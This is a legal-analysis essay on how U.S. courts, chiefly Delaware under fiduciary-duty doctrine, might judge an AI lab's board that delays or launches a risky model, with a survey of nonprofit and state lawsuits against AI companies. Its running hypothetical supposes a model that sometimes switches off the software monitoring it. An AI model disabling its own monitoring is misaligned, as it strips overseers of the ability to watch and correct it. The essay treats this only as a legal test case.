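Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (Head Topics) describes a halt lasting long enough for safety measures to catch up.

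The nonprofits rely only on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can use it if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission. The four nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work, which may give them standing they would lack under charity law. A court would still have to agree that they used those resources to respond to the companies' conduct and not just to prepare the lawsuit.

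Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a general estimate about AI's future does not show that the next model from Google or Meta will cause harm.

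The order they want would also be hard to apply. A new model might be better than the old one at finding software flaws but worse at biology, and a judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. California's legislature has so far required frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but hasn't required them to stop development, and a judge may hesitate to go further.

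But the nonprofits have partly answered the frontier argument by suing five companies together. If a court stopped only OpenAI, the company could say that less careful rivals would take its place. An order against all five would largely preserve their relative positions, although Chinese labs and smaller American ones could keep working. Amodei and Altman have both said that the industry should coordinate its pace, and a common court order is one way to do that without any company having to slow down first.

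Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other defendants did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Restraint without a ruling on the board

Neither November lawsuit requires a judge to decide what OpenAI's directors owe to the mission. The business judgment rule protects directors against claims that they failed their own corporation, but it does not protect the corporation against claims by people it harms. Even if an oil refinery's directors honestly believe that its fumes are acceptable, a court can order the refinery to stop releasing them.

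A court could restrain OpenAI in the same way. If it ordered the company to finish certain security tests before training or running a powerful model, the directors would have to obey even if they accepted the frontier argument and thought delay was worse for humanity. Defying the order could also breach their duties to the corporation, because Delaware law does not let directors knowingly make a company break the law, however profitable or well-meant the violation.

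A settlement could have much the same effect. Bonta might drop the case in return for outside monitoring and secure test environments, and a judge could make the agreement enforceable. Bonta could also ask for terms that the 2025 memorandum lacks, such as a rule that staff report serious incidents to the Safety and Security Committee within days.

Other states have asked courts to restrain OpenAI. Florida sued the Foundation and Group in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight states filed lawsuits that seek, among other things, to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

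In response to Florida's request, OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without further safeguards. Pusateri added that safety rules should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". Training resumed on 1 October, so OpenAI would now have to defend the new safeguards if the judge considered an order.

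## How a court would judge a board that slows down and one that does not

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff find that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. They think they can fix the problem in six months and advise the directors to wait. The finance team estimates that waiting would cost $5 billion in revenue.

In the first case, the directors wait, and investors sue them over the lost money. In the second, the directors launch the model at once, and an attorney general sues them for endangering the mission. No court has decided a case like either one, so the predictions in this section are inferred from older rulings, mostly about ordinary companies. The directors would almost certainly win the first case. They would probably win the second too if they had studied the staff's findings, had no personal stake and honestly thought the launch served the mission. But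 they could lose the second case in several ways that don't apply to the first.

### The board that delays

The investors own stock in OpenAI Group, so they would sue Group's directors under Delaware corporation law. They could not simply complain that the directors ignored the $5 billion, because the safety-only rule in Group's certificate forbids the directors to weigh stockholders' losses in a safety decision. Under the business judgment rule, the investors would have to prove that the directors failed to inform themselves, had a personal interest in the delay or acted in bad faith.

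The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006) shows how hard that is. In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood talent agent, as its president. It dismissed him 14 months later and owed him severance worth about $130 million, so stockholders sued the directors who had approved his contract. The compensation committee had met for one hour, with other business on the agenda, and had seen a summary of the terms but no draft contract. The pay expert who had analyzed the deal did not attend, though the members could have phoned him.

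The directors still won, because the court considered it enough that two committee members who had worked with the expert explained his analysis to the others. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, unless the expert's work is so poor that they should have questioned it. This suggests that OpenAI's directors could rely on a written finding from their own safety staff, even if the finding later proved too cautious.

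The investors' most helpful precedent would be eBay's lawsuit against the directors of craigslist. The judge used all three of the standards of review that Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists for Delaware. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who together controlled craigslist, had taken three measures against eBay on the same day, and Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a law firm's summary, gives the result for each:

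- They staggered the election of directors. The judge applied the business judgment rule and upheld this.
- They adopted a rights plan, a takeover defense that kept eBay from selling all its shares in one block. The judge applied enhanced scrutiny and canceled the plan.
- They issued new stock that cut eBay's stake from 28.4% to 24.9%, just below the 25% it needed to elect one of the three directors. The judge applied entire fairness, because the two men were on both sides of the deal, and canceled the stock.

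How closely a court reviews a board's decision depends on the type of decision. Holding back a product for safety reasons is an ordinary business decision, not a defense against a takeover, so a court would probably apply the business judgment rule to the six-month delay.

That rule leaves room for restraint even at an ordinary company. In the Delaware opinion, the judge wrote that the business judgment rule would keep him from questioning a rational judgment that higher wages or a particular corporate culture eventually benefits stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost on the rights plan because enhanced scrutiny required them to prove such a benefit. They had not evaluated any alternative strategies, and they were open about not wanting to maximize stockholders' wealth.

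Investors who want more restraint from a board get little help from Delaware law either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the damage its business did to the rest of the economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. So a pension fund probably could not force Meta to delay a dangerous model by pointing to the harm a disaster would do to the fund's other holdings. OpenAI Group's directors don't need that argument to justify a delay, because their mission already covers harm to everyone.

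Even if the investors had a good claim, they would struggle to get a useful remedy. Disney's stockholders first sued in January 1997 and lost their final appeal in June 2006. A six-month delay would be over long before a case that slow was decided. To end the delay sooner, OpenAI's investors would need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial. They would have to show that they were likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the order would do more good than harm. Money can normally repair lost revenue, and a judge would also be reluctant to order a company to release a model that its safety staff think is unsafe.

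The investors would have a much better case if they found evidence of a hidden motive. The judge in the craigslist case concluded that Newmark and Buckmaster had really adopted the rights plan to punish eBay for competing with them. If emails showed that OpenAI's directors had delayed the model to help a rival in which they owned shares, the staff's advice would not protect them.

### The board that releases

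Two sets of directors could be responsible for the launch. Group's directors approved it, and the Foundation's directors did not use their powers to stop it. An attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its charitable purpose, but would probably have to rely on the restructuring agreements to challenge the vote by Group's directors. Because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on Group's board, the two claims would be against mostly the same people.

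The main Delaware authority on charity directors is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The charity in that case, the F.M. Kirby Foundation, resembled the OpenAI Foundation in several ways. It had about 80% of its assets in one company, Alleghany, and Fred Kirby, the founder's grandson, led both the foundation and Alleghany. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of its Alleghany shares by 1986, so in 1985 it exchanged them with Alleghany for American Express shares. Delaware's attorney general argued that the exchange was unfair to the charity.

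He wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost completely bars trustees from deals in which they have a personal interest. The court refused because the founder had set up a corporation, and people who choose that form also choose its more flexible rules. Courts therefore cannot second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' decisions any more than they can with business directors.

But the court added that because a charity has a limited purpose, the people who control it owe it a special duty to promote its goals and protect its assets. An action that jeopardizes the assets or is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. Directors have discretion only within those powers, so the business judgment rule would not protect such an action. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law lets the state's attorney general ask a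 court to stop a corporation from carrying on unauthorized business, though a completed act isn't void just because the corporation lacked the power to do it.

In the second case, the staff have identified a threat. It is harder to say whether the threat is palpable, because a model that sometimes switches off its monitor might cause a disaster or might only inconvenience its engineers. The court did not define "palpable", but its treatment of Fred Kirby suggests that the standard is hard to meet. Kirby had secretly appointed his wife and children as the charity's members, removed his siblings from the board and allegedly falsified the minutes of a meeting. The court found no threat to the charity in any of this, partly because the charity's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his direction.

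OpenAI's directors could also cite the half of the rule about protecting assets, because a six-month delay might lower the value of the Foundation's stake in Group. Read literally, the rule might then forbid both the launch and the delay. The court is very unlikely to have meant that, since it accepted a charity with most of its money in one stock. The better reading is that a charity's assets exist to serve its goals, so directors may accept a temporary loss to avoid a serious threat to those goals.

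If the directors read the staff's findings, questioned them and recorded why they thought an immediate launch was better for humanity, a court would probably let the launch stand, even if the judge disagreed. The directors might have written that extra monitoring would catch the problem, or that a careless rival was about to release something worse.

### Facts that would change the second case

**Conflicted directors.** All four of the Kirby charity's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, and two of them also sat on Alleghany's board. The Delaware Supreme Court thought those two had a possible motive to favor Alleghany over the charity. It considered the other two conflicted because their shares could have tempted them to do the same.

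By analogy, a Foundation director who owned shares in Group would have a conflict when deciding whether to halt a profitable launch. The presence of nine directors on both boards is weaker evidence of a conflict, because both of OpenAI's boards must serve the same mission on safety issues, whereas the Kirby charity wanted a high price for its shares and Alleghany wanted a low one. A court would probably care more about how many of the nine had a financial stake in Group or in a supplier that would profit from the launch.

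If most of them did, the judge might apply entire fairness, and the directors would have to prove that they had acted fairly. The Kirby directors did so. Their lawyer had bargained with Alleghany's bankers for more than a month, and the charity got the market price for its shares, which was better than it could have got elsewhere. A launch has no price, but a judge could still compare it with the directors' other options, such as a release to a few hundred customers.

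The directors could avoid much of this difficulty by letting independent colleagues decide. The court in *Oberly* explained that a neutral group of directors can approve a deal in which the others have an interest. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are not on Group's board. If neither had a stake and both approved the launch after hearing from outside experts, a court would probably return to the business judgment rule. If both opposed it and the other nine went ahead, the launch would look much worse to the court.

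Suppose the minutes of the launch meeting cover pricing and marketing but do not mention the monitoring problem or show that the board weighed the mission. A judge would first ask whether the directors knew about the problem.

In the Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court separated carelessness from bad faith. Even gross negligence, such as failing to learn the important facts, is not bad faith by itself. Bad faith includes an intent to harm the company, but it also includes "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". An earlier ruling in the same case described this as an attitude of "we don't care about the risks". The court gave three examples:

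- acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests
- acting with the intent to break the law
- deliberately failing to act when one knows one has a duty to.

If nobody told OpenAI's directors about the monitoring problem, the attorney general could at most accuse them of carelessness, unless they had deliberately avoided finding out. If they had the staff's report and chose not to discuss it, she could argue that they knew their duty and disregarded it. The second accusation could be very expensive for them, because a corporation's certificate can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for knowingly disregarding their duty.

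A board paper warning that a delay would cost $5 billion would be routine at Meta, but at OpenAI it would be evidence of a breach if the directors were worried about the share price. It would not be if they wanted the money for safety research. Most such papers would probably give both reasons, and the judge would have to decide which one had persuaded the directors.

Group's directors might rely on Section 365(c) of the PBC law, which protects directors who fail to balance competing interests. The attorney general could answer that they had no interests to balance under the safety-only rule, so the protection does not apply. No court appears to have decided this point.

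The attorney general's simplest claim would arise if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered a halt to the model's release and Group released it anyway. She would have to prove only that the committee had used its power and that the company had broken the restructuring agreements by ignoring it, not that the model was dangerous.

The claim would be harder to make if the Foundation's full board lifted the halt first, since it is unclear from the published terms whether it can. If it can, and the directors explained their decision in writing, a court would probably give them some deference. If they gave no explanation, a judge might suspect that they did not want to write down their real reason.

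### Breaking a safety law for profit

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Its owner, Massey Energy, had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety. Investigators later found that nearly 79% of 1,803 dust samples from the mine failed to meet federal rules meant to prevent explosions. Stockholders sued Massey's directors and then tried to stop the sale of the company, arguing that the price did not include the value of their claims.

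The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to stop the sale in 2011, but the judge thought the claims against the directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The independent directors pointed to safety reviews and improved statistics, but the judge said the stockholders had presented enough evidence to suggest that the directors had made only a token effort. He also explained that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation if they knowingly cause it to break the law for profit, because the state allows corporations to conduct only lawful business.

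This matters for AI because SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Suppose OpenAI's framework promised that no model would launch until its monitoring passed a certain test, and this model's monitoring had failed. OpenAI would lose $5 billion in revenue by waiting, while the maximum penalty for launching is $1 million per violation. Directors might decide to launch and pay the fine, but under the Massey ruling that would be disloyal even if it made the company richer.

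A sincere belief that OpenAI knew better than the legislature would not help the directors much. Massey's chief executive had publicly called it silly to think government inspectors knew more about mine safety than he did, and the judge answered that companies may lobby to change a law but must obey it in the meantime. The directors would have a good defense if they had honestly misunderstood the framework, especially if lawyers had told them it did not require the test.

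Massey's stockholders never got a final ruling on the directors' conduct in that lawsuit. The sale went through, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims years later (*In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*), mainly because stockholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the company's behalf. An attorney general enforcing a charity's purpose owns no shares, so she should not face that problem.

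### What a judge could order

If the attorney general learned of the launch in time, she could ask for a preliminary injunction. She would find irreparable harm easier to prove than the investors would, because no payment could undo a disaster. But she would also need to show that she was likely to win, and for that she would probably need one of the facts above as well as the staff's warning.

After the launch, a judge could order OpenAI to withdraw the model, much as the craigslist judge canceled the rights plan. The order would work fairly well for a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can cut off access, but it would be nearly useless if the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, were already public, since anyone could have copied them.

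The attorney general in *Oberly* asked the court for a less drastic remedy, which was to add enough independent directors to outvote the Kirby family and make the charity get an investment bank's opinion on the share exchange. The court found it odd that he would let directors he considered unfaithful stay in office. The same remedy would suit an AI lab better, because a judge could order independent directors to reconsider the launch with the help of an outside safety review and would not have to choose a release date.

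A director might also have to give up personal profits. According to *Oberly*, it is disloyal to profit from an organization's confidential information even if the organization loses nothing. If a director knew of an unannounced launch and bought shares in the lab's chip supplier, a court could take away the gain without deciding whether the launch was wise.

Courts also enforce specific instructions more readily than general duties. The Kirby charity's certificate required at least three members, but Fred Kirby was its only member for 11 years. The court said a timely lawsuit to make him appoint others would have succeeded. But he had filled the places by then, so the court had nothing left to order. If OpenAI failed to publish the annual report that the restructuring agreements require, an attorney general who sued would probably win quickly, and OpenAI could end the dispute just as quickly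 by publishing the report.

### Why judges examine process and motive more readily than pace

Judges are used to working out who knew what and why they acted. In the 37-day Disney trial, the court used the chief executive's telephone log to help confirm that he had called the other directors about hiring Ovitz. In the craigslist case, the judge heard the two directors testify and did not believe their stated reason for the rights plan.

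Judges can also assess a decision's substance when they have something to measure it against. In *Oberly* the shares had a market price, and in the Massey case federal rules set a standard for the dust. Six months of testing has no market price, and no law sets how long a lab must test a model that switches off its monitor. A judge would have to estimate the results of launching now, in three months or in six, and what rivals would do in each case. The safety staff and the executives may disagree about these forecasts, and neither side could prove its own before the launch.

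If judges mostly check the process, directors may learn to produce good paperwork for decisions they have already made. The Massey ruling gives some protection against this, because the judge considered the company's continuing violations as well as the directors' safety reviews. But he could do that because inspectors had recorded the violations. An attorney general suing OpenAI would need similar evidence, such as a series of staff warnings that the board discussed but never acted on.

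A thin record can help directors under the business judgment rule, because the attorney general has to prove her case and missing minutes leave her with less evidence. Under entire fairness, the same gap would hurt the directors because they would carry the burden of proof. Both sides would therefore fight hard over whether most of the directors were conflicted.

A director who had voted against the launch could fill some gaps as a witness. Her colleagues might be able to remove her from the board, because Delaware courts give charities some freedom over their membership. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* describes a 2014 ruling that the Sudan Relief Fund had validly removed a director who had accused the others of breaching their duties. She could still testify after being removed, and a removal soon after a safety dispute would look suspicious.

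At Anthropic, the case of a board that slows down would probably end the same way. If the board did not slow down, a stockholder would have to bring the claim about the directors' duties, and could not rely on a safety-only rule or an ignored order to halt. The main grounds for challenging the directors would be conflicts of interest, a missing record and a knowing breach of SB 53.

### Five choices a board might make

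The table applies these rulings to OpenAI. Every entry is an inference, since no court has judged any of these choices at an AI lab.

| Board's choice | Likely standard | Fact most likely to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a model for six months on the safety staff's advice | Business judgment rule | A hidden motive, such as helping a rival in which directors own shares |
| Launch against the staff's advice after studying it | Business judgment rule | Board papers that count investors' profits as a reason to launch |
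| Launch although the SSC has ordered a halt | Little or no deference, because the launch breaks the restructuring agreements | A valid decision by the Foundation's board to lift the halt |
| Sign a large computing contract with a supplier in which most directors own shares | Entire fairness | Approval by independent directors who had good advice |
| Launch without a test that the company's published safety framework requires | No deference if the directors knew they were breaking SB 53 | Legal advice that the framework did not require the test |
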